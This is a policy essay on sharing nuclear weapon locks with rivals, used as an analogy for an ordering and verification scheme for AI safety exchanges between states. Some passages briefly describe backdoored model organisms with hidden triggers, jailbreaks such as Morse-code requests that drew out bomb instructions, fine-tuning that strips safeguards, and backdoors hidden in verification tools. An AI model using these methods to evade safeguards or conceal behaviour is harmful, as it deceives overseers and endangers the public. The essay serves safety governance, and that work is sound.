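| China | 1990–99 | Basic protection | Washington withheld advanced devices |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | A $100 million package of basic measures | Pakistan feared a hidden kill switch in anything more advanced |
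| Russia | 1994–2007 | More complex safety and monitoring technology, through joint projects | Each side kept its warhead designs secret |

Ding's explanation depends on how complicated the technology was. A government can share a simple idea by announcing it, and the rival's engineers can implement it themselves. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together. Weapons laboratories will allow this only if they trust each other not to use it for spying. Ding argues that this trust comes from earlier joint work.

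### What a permissive action link does

A permissive action link (PAL) blocks the circuits that arm or launch a nuclear weapon until somebody enters the right code. The soldiers guarding the weapon don't have the code, which their superiors release only when they want the weapon used. A thief or a rebellious officer could therefore take the weapon but not fire it.

Devices separate from the permissive action link (PAL) keep a weapon safe in a fire or a plane crash. In many modern warheads, an electrical barrier surrounds the parts that start the explosion. A switch called a strong link keeps the firing circuit open until the weapon receives the proper signal. Components called weak links fail early in a fire, so the weapon becomes inoperable before the heat can damage the strong link.

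The earliest PALs were little more than locks. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours. Six-digit codes would take nearly four months, and a lock that disables the weapon after a few wrong guesses would defeat this method. But a thief might also cut the lock out and rewire the weapon, so designers moved the protection deeper into the warhead. Some later versions store the weapon's firing instructions in encrypted form, so it cannot detonate properly without the code, and tampering can wreck the weapon.

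Outsiders still have to guess at much of how permissive action links (PALs) lock nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a talk by the computer security researcher Bellovin, combined the documented history with speculation about how the locks work. He quoted a weapons designer who compared bypassing a PAL to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end," according to research!rsc's *Permissive Access Links* (2008).

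These improvements made PALs harder to share. An American official could explain the early idea, a coded switch in the arming circuit with the code kept at headquarters, without helping a rival open an American lock. But to explain why nobody can bypass a later PAL, an engineer would have to describe how the warhead's firing circuits work, which would reveal something about American weapons and might help an enemy defeat the lock. The recipient would also have to reveal secrets, because an engineer could not help fit such a device without knowing about the recipient's warhead.

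Drawings would not be enough either. The lock must open for a genuine order after years of cold, vibration and storage, and never otherwise. Engineers learn much of what this requires from failed tests, which can reveal the parts that wear out first and the faults that inspections tend to miss.

### The Soviet Union hears about a lock

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe. In a public speech that December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described American precautions against unauthorized use. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers, and through contacts in Chicago.

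Like one of Osgood's initiatives, the speech was public, took little effort and did not depend on a reply. It came two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments had good reason to worry about losing control of a weapon. They did not need a treaty, an inspection or much trust, and the Soviet Union could use the idea without believing anything else the Americans told it.

Ding finds later signs that Soviet forces had adopted such locks. This is weaker evidence of success than it may seem, because the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to keep launch decisions away from field commanders, and Soviet engineers could have thought of a coded switch on their own. The American example may also have mattered by showing that a nuclear power was willing to lock its own weapons and did not think the locks would make them useless in a war.

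### China asks for more than it gets

China's interest in PALs began before the period Ding covers. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site as a private citizen in 1982. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Agnew's hosts asked for help with PALs, but the Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and championed cooperation with China, so he knows the history unusually well but is hardly neutral.

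American scientists made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999, and the Chinese repeatedly asked for PALs. China apparently had much to gain from American help. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues concluded that Chinese designers had concentrated on making warheads reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe," so an accident that set off the explosive at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much less likely to go off in an accident.

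Hecker wanted to start with scientific research, which he considered the best way to build trust, and he included weapons safety among the areas for early work. But the State Department confined the program to nonproliferation and to methods of guarding and tracking nuclear material, and officials from six agencies oversaw it. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the first substantive joint project as a demonstration of guarding and tracking methods at a civilian site in June 1998.

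This was a cautious choice, but it did not suit the Chinese weapons laboratory, which mostly wanted to cooperate on fundamental science. Hu Side, who had led the laboratory, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Washington had started with the subject least sensitive for the United States, but it was of little interest to the scientists whose trust Washington would need before discussing warheads. Hecker thinks the Americans lost the close ties they had formed through earlier visits.

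The United States was also slow to return Chinese openness. In 1990 China let five American visitors into Lop Nur, three of whom were associated with intelligence analysis. Chinese weapons officials asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, but the Energy Department refused.

In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen American warhead designs. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified information through espionage, but thought China had probably used it in developing its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess what laboratory contacts with China might contribute to safety. By then, members of Congress were hostile to such contacts, and China broke them off.

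Both sides later tried to revive the program. General Qian Shaojun, who led Chinese warhead research, wanted a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The wording mattered to him personally because the Cox report had led many people in China to believe that the country's weapons pioneers had relied on stolen secrets. Linton Brooks, who headed the American nuclear weapons agency, found that his colleagues in the Bush administration would accept "legal" but not "beneficial." The letter would have revealed nothing about American weapons, but Washington never sent one that met Qian's conditions, and direct cooperation between the weapons laboratories did not resume.

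Russia was another possible supplier for China. Hecker found that Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories began working together in 1992 and were still doing so in 2020, mainly on science relevant to weapons. In 1994, he and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. If it had, the American refusal only gave Russia contacts with China that the United States might have had.

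### Pakistan and the fear of a kill switch

After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States gave it a $100 million package of basic security measures but not advanced permissive action links (PALs), which lock weapons against unauthorized use. Pakistan was also wary of PALs, fearing that an American lock might contain a hidden kill switch.

This fear was hard to answer because any PAL can stop a weapon from firing, so the recipient has to be certain that nobody else can use it to do so. If Pakistan fitted American locks and India came to believe that Washington could disable the weapons, they would deter India less, even if no kill switch existed. Pakistan could try to take a lock apart to check, but a device designed to resist tampering is difficult to inspect, and even a skilled engineer might not find everything.

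A recipient can avoid most of this risk by building its own lock. The Soviet Union could do this in the 1960s because the idea was simple. A country that wants a more advanced lock must either use a foreign product it cannot fully check or have foreign engineers advise its own designers. Using foreign advisers gives the country more control over the lock but lets foreigners learn more about its weapons. So the recipient needs to trust the sender as well.

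### Russia and the habit of working together

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists took their instruments to each other's test sites and measured an underground nuclear explosion at each. They were testing how well different methods could measure the size of an explosion, because the two governments disagreed about how to verify limits on testing. The scientists had to agree on where to drill, what equipment to bring and which data each side would receive. This gave them practice in deciding what visitors needed to know and what had to stay secret.

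Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. The United States and Russia then cooperated on more sensitive matters, including a monitoring project called TOBOS, under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which Ding follows from 1994 to 2007. Scientists who knew each other could solve a problem together over several meetings, which let them pass on knowledge that a report would have left out.

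American and Russian participants also used what they called "negative guidance" to avoid giving away secrets. For example, an American who saw a flaw in a Russian proposal could say it would not work, without describing the American design. Ruling out a design still reveals some information. If only five designs are plausible and the American rules out four, the Russian knows which one is left. Negative guidance therefore protects secrets best when there are many possible answers and the adviser does not rule out too many.

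### How far trust and complexity explain the results

The best evidence for Ding's view of complexity comes from within the Chinese and Pakistani cases. In both, the United States shared basic measures and withheld advanced ones. Within each case, relations with the recipient were roughly constant, so a general lack of goodwill cannot explain the difference. But advanced devices also reveal more about warheads than fences or inventories do, so officials might have refused to share an equally sensitive device even if it had been simple.

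One alternative explanation is that the United States had stronger motives to help some countries than others. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials were extremely worried about Russian weapons and nuclear material and spent heavily on securing both. This probably explains part of the Russian program's success. It doesn't explain why the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs when the two countries were much more hostile, or why it withheld PALs from Pakistan despite being worried enough to spend $100 million there.

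The law explains less about which countries received help than officials sometimes claimed. The Nonproliferation Treaty did not exist when McNaughton spoke. It forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state because it tested a weapon before 1967. The legal objection to helping Pakistan, which does not have that status, was therefore stronger than the objection to helping China. Russia received much more help than China, although both have the same status under the treaty.

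How the recipient stores its warheads may also matter, because a state that keeps them apart from its missiles has less need for permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use. This could help explain why Pakistan was not more eager for PALs. But China also long stored most of its warheads separately, and it still asked for them.

Ding's claim about trust is harder to test than his claim about complexity. US-Soviet relations were already improving in 1988, which made the Joint Verification Experiment possible, and that improvement might have led to later cooperation on warheads even without the experiment. RAND also concludes from the history of PALs that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, but that conclusion fits Russia in the 1990s better than the Soviet Union in 1962.

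The Chinese case suggests that trust between scientists is not enough. By 1994 Los Alamos had been receiving Chinese scientists for 16 years, and Hecker describes his Chinese hosts as open and candid. Officials in Washington still feared espionage, and Congress later became even more suspicious. Ding could fairly reply that these visits were not comparable to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans and Soviets completed a difficult task together at each other's most secret sites. Even so, a government planning to exchange alignment techniques would need to build confidence among its own officials and legislators as well as among engineers.

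Hecker also says that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China clearly had more to learn. The United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, compared with 45 or 46 for China. A careless remark that might tell a Russian designer little he did not already know could save a Chinese designer years of work. Similar levels of knowledge may therefore have done as much as trust to make the Russian program possible.

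There are only four cases and at least as many plausible explanations, so comparing the cases cannot cleanly separate the explanations. The United States was also the sender every time. Interviews help show what participants were thinking, but scientists who took part in an exchange may give their own friendships much of the credit. Ding's argument is most useful as a warning that a method that worked for a simple idea may fail for a complex device.

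### Whether safer weapons invite riskier deployment

Locks also carry a danger of risk compensation, because a state that trusts them may put weapons in more places or keep them readier to fire. PALs made it easier for the United States to keep nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe, after members of Congress had worried about who controlled the weapons there. Giving a rival the same confidence in its locks could therefore bring more of its weapons closer to use.

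Supporters of sharing replied at the time that Soviet weapons already existed and that an unauthorized launch could start a war with the United States. Refusing to help would not make the Soviet Union disarm. This reply is strong when a rival already has many weapons ready to fire.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state has 100 weapons ready to fire, each with a one in 100,000 chance of unauthorized use in a year. The total risk is about 0.1 percent a year. If locks cut each weapon's risk by 90 percent, the total falls to about 0.01 percent, and it would return to its original level only if the state kept 1,000 weapons ready.

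Sharing locks is harder to defend when the recipient keeps its weapons unassembled, as Pakistan reportedly did, because having locks might lead it to assemble them. The sender might ask the recipient to promise not to change its deployments, but would have trouble enforcing that promise after handing over the technology.

Safety work can also make weapons more capable. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker's delegation that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. China conducted one that same week. According to the researcher Hui Zhang, whose history Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads that later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did demonstrate insensitive explosives in another test in July 1996, so safety was not merely an excuse. The same series of tests served both purposes, and a foreign adviser would have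 had trouble helping with one without helping with the other.

### What the cases suggest about order and adoption

Beginning an exchange with whatever the sender considers harmless, though natural, can use up time and goodwill if the recipient has little use for it, as the Chinese case shows. Hecker's alternative, starting with basic science, appealed more to the Chinese. He believes China was less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people, used computer models and tested them against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory largely on American lines. Hecker offers this account in reply to people who attribute China's progress to theft, but it also means that friendly scientific contact may have taught China how to run a better weapons program. The tacit knowledge that makes a safety technique usable can be valuable for other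 purposes too.

A recipient also has to believe it has a problem before it will use a solution. In 2004 Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China. They changed their minds only after several visits and workshops, with examples from the United States and Kazakhstan. The United States and China then improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material near venues for the 2008 Olympics. Brandt and Hecker later concentrated on defining threats and deciding what security systems should do, because China could by then build whatever equipment it thought essential. Describing a danger may therefore be a better first disclosure than offering a device to prevent it, especially when the recipient's engineers are good.

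The recipient may still refuse. Pakistan's concern about a kill switch gave it a reason to reject even a free and effective lock. Before developing a disclosure, a sender should find out whether the recipient would want a finished tool, a description it can use to build its own, or nothing. If the recipient refuses, the sender has at least revealed no secrets.

Adoption is harder to judge than refusal. It is unclear whether China fitted PALs to its weapons, although it asked for them more than 40 years ago. Even Hecker's account gives mixed evidence on simpler measures. He says he is not sure how much the military laboratories adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with them after the Cox report. Elsewhere he says he believes cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. Both could be true, but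 American visitors saw the improvements at civilian sites and had to infer the rest.

Contact has since become rarer. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, reports that competition between the two countries has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI helped host an unofficial meeting of experts at a training center outside Beijing that the two governments had jointly opened ten years earlier. Such meetings keep people in touch but do not give them access to the inside of a warhead.

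### Where the likeness to AI fails

A permissive action link (PAL) controls who can use a weapon but does not change its explosive power. An alignment technique affects what an AI system does after an authorized person switches it on, so it can also make the system more capable. The closest AI equivalent to a PAL would be a control that stops unauthorized people from starting or copying a system, which is only a small part of AI safety.

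Warheads also change slowly, so a lock may protect a weapon for decades after a state fits it. Developers can retrain or replace an AI model within months, and the old model's test results are weak evidence about the new one. A state that adopts a technique this year may have stopped using it by next year without deciding to abandon it.

Governments owned the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, so they could decide what to disclose and when. Private companies develop much of the most advanced AI, and their researchers publish some safety methods. A government may therefore have less to withhold than the United States had with PALs, and a company may already have shared what the government's rival most wanted.

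The fear of hidden access also applies to AI, but building one's own version protects against it less fully. Engineers can understand every part of a mechanical lock they build from a description, but they may not be able to explain everything learned by a model they train with a rival's data or software. A suspicious recipient would probably accept a written test procedure more readily than a trained model, because the procedure is easier to examine.

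The United States also knew far more about its locks than anyone now knows about controlling advanced AI. Its engineers could try to break a PAL, fix the weakness and test it again before deciding whether to tell a rival. An alignment technique may work in every test and still fail in a new situation, so a sender could unintentionally give its rival false confidence. A rival that adopted the technique as the sender hoped might then deploy an unsafe system because it trusted the technique.

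## Which AI safety knowledge to offer first

The United States began nuclear cooperation with China on the subject least sensitive for Washington, but the Chinese weapons laboratory had little use for that subject. A government choosing its first AI disclosure could also make the mistake of offering something its rival has little use for, or it could disclose something it later regrets. Bucknall and colleagues probably offer the most detailed comparison of the options so far. They asked which areas of technical AI safety research rivals could work on together without too much danger to either.

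### Four areas and four risks

The first risk they identified is that joint work could advance the most capable AI systems anywhere, including dangerous ones. The second is that it could help the rival more than the sender, so that a leading state loses part of its lead. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do damage. They considered each of these risks in four areas of research.

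| Area | What rivals would work on | Main danger | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Ways to confirm a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Written procedures, standards and definitions | A state promotes standards that favor its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | A partner uses them to build harmful systems | More challenging |
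| Evaluations | Methods for testing what a system can do and how safely it behaves | Methods that draw out a system's best performance also help the rival | More challenging |

Verification ranks well in this comparison because it confirms claims that both sides already know about. If State A declares that it trained a model on a certain dataset, State B has to check only that claim, which reveals much less than working out from scratch what the model learned from. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used does nothing to improve the model.

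Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors who visit a data center to count chips will also see how the owner protects it. A rival that helps design a checking tool might hide a backdoor in it to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

Protocols are a good first offer because they mostly contain what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to draft them. The danger is more political, because World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards. In practice, this has let Chinese organizations promote standards and then impose them on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse an exception.

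The other two areas vary more than the judgments on them suggest. Testing whether a chatbot produces false or biased statements reveals almost nothing relevant to national security, but a numerical test of whether a model can help build a weapon lets anyone trying to develop such a model measure their progress. Partners can use shared computers for almost any purpose, but each can also see more easily what the other is doing with them.

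Bucknall and colleagues reached these judgments by reasoning through each combination of risk and area, with examples from existing research. They did not run experiments, weight the risks, or compare the benefits of working in each area, and they don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese ministry might rank the areas differently.

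The study has a larger gap for an exchange of alignment techniques, because none of its four areas covers training methods, the knowledge most likely to change how a rival's weapons behave. Verification may be safe to share partly because it lets states confirm promises they have made about safety but does not by itself make anyone's AI safer.

### Later work on the same question

In April 2025 more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out the results in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They cite Bucknall and colleagues and agree that every developer has an interest in sharing some verification mechanisms and risk-management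 standards, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety.

They add some risk evaluations to the list, along with carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk. But they distinguish testing for a dangerous capability from finding ways to get more of it out of a system, which they think could be too sensitive to share. Five of Bucknall's co-authors contributed to the Singapore document, so its agreement with their study is not independent confirmation.

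Verification also appeals to people planning for competition. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the US government might run its own project to build AI that equals or outperforms humans in every cognitive area, and she recommends working with other countries on verification standards.

The US government seems ready to discuss evaluations early. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This need not contradict Bucknall and colleagues, because a general account of best practices is closer to what they call a protocol.

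In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, to find where the two countries already think alike. They found strong overlap on the problem of unreliable systems, moderate overlap on interpretability, model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and weak overlap on risk assessments and information disclosure.

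This makes protocols look somewhat harder than Bucknall and colleagues suggest, since a protocol for reporting incidents has to specify who tells whom what. The comparison is also dated, because many of the American passages came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

### Criteria for ordering disclosures

A government needs to judge particular disclosures, and research areas are too broad for that. Six criteria cover most of what it has to consider.

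The first is capability uplift, which depends on what the recipient could have achieved anyway. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) measures this for individuals as the advantage a determined user gains from a model over the documents, search engines and software already available. For a state, the comparison should also include what its own laboratories know and what its spies have obtained. A training method might therefore give a small country considerable uplift and China none.

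A sender should also ask what a disclosure would reveal about faults in its own systems, and whether the recipient could use it to attack those systems or anyone else's. These two risks often occur together, but a method can help an attacker without exposing a particular fault. For example, Song and colleagues explain that developers make models more robust mainly by training them on inputs designed to make them fail. A full account of this training would tell the recipient how to produce such inputs.

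When safety knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, the sender can stop helping by recalling its engineers, but either side may learn too much during their visits.

The fifth criterion is the harm a disclosure could do if it reached third parties. A trained model is especially risky because anyone who obtains the file can alter it. Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo a model's safeguards. An armed group might then be able to use the model without them.

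Finally, the sender should consider how easily it could check whether the rival has adopted what it sent. Unlike the risks above, easy checking can be a reason to send something earlier. The ratings below are rough judgments that would vary with the details.

| Item | Uplift | Exposure of sender's faults | Use in attack | Need for tacit knowledge | Harm if it spreads | Ease of checking adoption |
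|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and test protocols | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Results on openly available models | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Interpretability tools | Uncertain | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Methods that train a model to follow instructions | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Collections of known failures | Low | High, unless repaired | High | Low | High | Medium |
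| Evidence from deployed military systems | Low | High | High | Medium | High | Low |

Collections of failures are among the most valuable and most dangerous items to share. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that a researcher learns more from the 0.1 percent of cases that failed than from a score of 99.9 percent. If a drone passes 9,990 of 10,000 tests, an engineer can use the ten failures to decide what to fix, but an enemy can also use them to plan an attack. A sender can reduce this danger by starting with faults it has already repaired, as long as its newer systems don't have them.

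Interpretability tools, which help researchers see what happens inside a model, are hard to place in the order of disclosure. They might reveal that a model represents a situation as deceptive before it does anything wrong. But Song and colleagues describe many current tools for explaining a model's behavior as unreliable, and researchers are still trying to make inspecting a model's internals better at finding flaws than testing it from outside. So a recipient could become more confident in its system without good reason.

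A single severe risk can rule out a disclosure, as with faults in nuclear command or early-warning systems, so adding up the ratings would be a mistake. For the remaining items, the sender can estimate its net loss by subtracting the expected benefit of adoption from the harm, as in the earlier bargaining example.

Suppose sharing an interpretability tool would harm A by 2 units through uplift and exposure, and B's adoption of it would benefit A by 3. If the chance of adoption is 20 percent, A's expected net loss is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Sharing a test procedure might harm A by 2.5 and also benefit it by 3 if B adopts the procedure. If A can check adoption easily and puts the chance at 70 percent, its expected net loss is 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4. A should offer the procedure first, even though it is riskier to hand over than the tool.

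### When an alignment technique makes AI stronger

The table rates instruction-following methods high for uplift because training a model to follow instructions, as with RLHF, can also make it more useful. It is less clear how often safety and capability rise together.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a measure of their general ability. Scores on many of the tests correlated strongly with ability. If A sent B such a test and B's scores improved, B might have built a more capable model rather than a safer one.

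*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a less consistent pattern in 41 models from 12 developers. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged −0.14 on tests of misalignment and +0.26 on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Across all the models, the correlation for jailbreaks was +0.34, with a plausible range from 0.03 (almost no relationship) to 0.60 (a fairly strong one). Developers can evidently build equally capable models that differ in safety.

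Both studies compare finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one training method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is more useful here because the researchers changed the training itself, adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns. This improved the model's alignment and only marginally affected its general capabilities. The researchers also expect developers to prefer methods that are simple to apply and have a low "safety tax," the performance a developer gives up for safety.

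This creates an awkward choice for a sender. A method with a heavy tax gives a rival no uplift, but the rival will probably not use it. If a method improves performance, that gain attracts the rival but also worries the sender. The best early candidates have little effect on performance in either direction.

Tests of general ability also miss much of the uplift that matters in war. For example, commanders will use drones more if the drones reliably obey. Bucknall and colleagues recognize this when they warn that safety research can make a system more suitable for deployment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) goes further, arguing that some alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Precise control over an AI system also helps an operator who wants to cause harm with it.

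The paper recommends looking for techniques that prevent AI systems from taking over but don't give operators such fine control. It also recommends that technical papers on alignment include a short assessment of dual-use risk. A government could require the same assessment before each disclosure. By this reasoning, A might share a method that makes drones stop on command before sharing one that makes them carry out any instruction. The first method still makes the drones more usable, but it gives B's commanders less new control over them.

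### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below assumes that A knows more than B about controlling military AI. In rounds two, three and five, both sides release their material at the same time. In rounds one and four, A goes first because B has to respond to what A sends.

| Round | A gives | B gives | What they confirm before going on | If one side stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A definition of an AI incident and a protocol for testing whether a system obeys a stop order | Its own definition and proposed changes to the protocol | Both classify at least 18 of 20 invented incidents the same way | The other has lost almost nothing and can publish its draft |
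| 2 | Results from using the protocol on three openly available models | Its results on the same models | Each repeats some of the other's tests and gets similar results | The other keeps its failure records |
| 3 | Repaired faults from retired civilian systems | Repaired faults from its own retired civilian systems | Each reproduces the other's faults and finds one planted in a small model | The other withholds its newer records |
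| 4 | An interpretability tool and a method for training systems to stop on command, in several parts | Results from using each part, and permission for A's engineers to watch tests | The method reduces failures, and B still uses it after updating its system | A recalls its engineers and withholds the remaining parts |
| 5 | How often a deployed military system failed to obey, without the conditions that caused it | Similar evidence about one of its own systems | Each is satisfied that the evidence is genuine | Both return to exchanging repaired faults |

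The first round is harder than it looks because the two governments may classify the same event differently. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes how, in spring 2026, a false intelligence report produced by AI almost led to war between the United States and China while American forces were operating against Iran. One government might count this as an AI incident and the other as an ordinary intelligence error. The invented cases would reveal such differences before a real crisis did.

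In the second round, the two sides need to know how similar their results should be. Suppose each runs 400 trials on the same model, and A finds that the model ignores the stop order in 5 percent of them. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to about three percentage points, so 7 percent from B would agree with A's result, but 12 percent would suggest that one side had run the test differently or invented its numbers.

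The planted faults in the third round are based on model organisms, a term taken by analogy from laboratory mice. Researchers deliberately give a model a hidden flaw, such as harmful behavior that appears only after a certain trigger, to test whether a safety method can detect it. Song and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use such models to audit a developer's methods. In an exchange between rivals, these models would let each side show that it can find faults without opening its real systems to the other.

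A takes its first serious risk in the fourth round. Suppose A's losses from the five rounds are 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 6, for a total of 10.4. If B takes A's third disclosure and stops, A has lost 1.4, or about 13 percent of the total. If B stops after taking all of the fourth, A has lost 4.4. If A divides the fourth round into six equal parts, it risks only 0.5 at a time. B would have to show results from each part before receiving the next, and A could confirm those results with the methods for checking adoption.

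The fifth round leaves out the conditions that cause failures because an enemy could use them to choose when to attack. Even a failure rate reveals something, and a government may reasonably decide never to reach this round. If the two sides do reach it, they should repeat it as they replace their systems, since a known last round would tempt each side to cheat.

If one side is merely late, the other should withhold its next disclosure until the missing material arrives, then resume at the same round. The working group should continue to meet in the meantime. If a side sends material that fails confirmation, the two sides should repeat the round with new material before moving on.

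### Whether low-risk disclosures are worth making

The items that are safest to share are often already public. Anyone can download the British and Singaporean testing platforms, and Song and colleagues published a glossary that defines alignment, control and verification. Offering a public test protocol gives a rival no uplift, but it also does nothing to make the rival's AI safer, because the rival could have obtained the protocol anyway.

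Such an offer also proves little about the sender's intentions, since a hostile state could make it just as easily. Even good conduct over several early rounds is weak evidence. In each round of the schedule, a state gives up two or three times as much as in the one before, and in the earlier bargaining example, a hostile state could gain by imitating a peaceful one once the steps grew by more than 48 percent. It would have good reason to behave well through round three and then take what A offered in round four.

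Easy rounds can also use up time. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy between rivals) can become an end in itself. Officials might then spend years refining definitions while their militaries deploy systems that neither side has tested properly.

Defenders of the low-risk-first rule can reply that the early rounds are mainly for building shared terms and working contacts. Shared terms are needed. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a safety benchmark from a Chinese state-linked institute placed hazardous chemicals under "content security," alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order addressed whether AI made chemical weapons easier to develop than the internet already did. Both governments could truthfully report testing a model for chemical risks, even though one had checked for forbidden text and the other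 for help building a weapon.

The same problem affects the AI crisis hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. According to The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told AFP that the hotline's value would depend on whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end. Engineers who have classified hypothetical incidents together would be better prepared to use it. They would also know whom to ask if a technique shared later did not work as described, which matters when the technique depends on tacit knowledge.

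This reply justifies only some kinds of low-risk disclosure. Scientists at the Singapore conference agreed on working definitions without their governments exchanging any secrets, so a state does not need several rounds to produce a glossary. They took part as individuals, and their agreement does not commit any defense ministry. Early rounds create valuable contacts only if they involve the people who would handle the later rounds. American contact with China's civilian nuclear institute, for example, left the US government unsure what the military laboratories had adopted.

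A broad statement of principle does even less to build such contacts. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. They could agree to this without any of their engineers meeting.

A sender can make the early rounds more useful by including something new, such as unpublished test results for the public models in round two. Song and colleagues mention that researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. If A found a similar fault in a model that B's ministries use, it could tell B before publishing. B could confirm the fault the same day and begin fixing it, and A would reveal nothing about its own weapons. This would still be weak evidence that A was peaceful,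 but it would give B a practical reason to continue the exchange.

Rivals should share some warnings without waiting for a scheduled exchange. Song and colleagues think it may be in a country's own interest to warn others that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world. If A discovers such a danger and loses less by revealing it than by leaving B exposed, A should tell B immediately, even if B has just missed a round.

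## Checking that a rival has adopted a shared technique

A government that shares an alignment technique gains safety only if its rival uses the technique, and each side has less reason to free-ride when it expects the other to use the techniques it receives. Asking the rival is not enough, because it could truthfully claim to have adopted the technique in several senses, and in most of them its weapons would be as unreliable as before.

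### Five claims that need different evidence

Suppose State A sends State B a method for training drones to stop when their operators order them to. B could then make any of the following claims.

| B's claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We received the method | Sensible questions from B's engineers | Nobody has used it |
| We applied it to a model | Results from a model trained with it | The model is a civilian chatbot |
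| We applied it to our military drones | Training records, or a proof tied to the drones' own software | The method does not suit drones, or B applied it badly |
| It works on our drones | Tests before and after training | The next update may undo it |
| We kept it after updates | Repeated tests, and a reliable record of what each drone runs | B may drop it later |

Each claim depends on the ones above it, so A's doubts accumulate. Suppose A is sure that B received the method and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B tried it on some model. If B did, A sees a 50 percent chance that B then used it on its drones, a 75 percent chance that it worked there if used, and an 80 percent chance that it kept working after later updates if it worked at first. A therefore puts the overall chance at 24 percent. If B demonstrates the method on a civilian model, A's estimate rises only to 30 percent.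 If B proves that the method works on its drones, the estimate rises to 80 percent.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar problem into two checks: whether a state ran what it declared, and whether the declared system has the required properties. B could truthfully declare that it trained its drones with A's method and still have drones that ignore orders. Or the drones might obey because B's engineers had solved the problem themselves, in which case A is safer but its disclosure made no difference. A could distinguish these cases by testing the drones before it sends the method, although B may not want A to see how badly they perform.

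### Tests by the other side or a neutral body

The most direct check is to order B's drones to stop and see whether they do. B would first commit to the software version to be tested. A, or an institute in a neutral country, would then choose situations that B had not seen, run the software in a simulator or watch a field trial, and count how often the drones obeyed.

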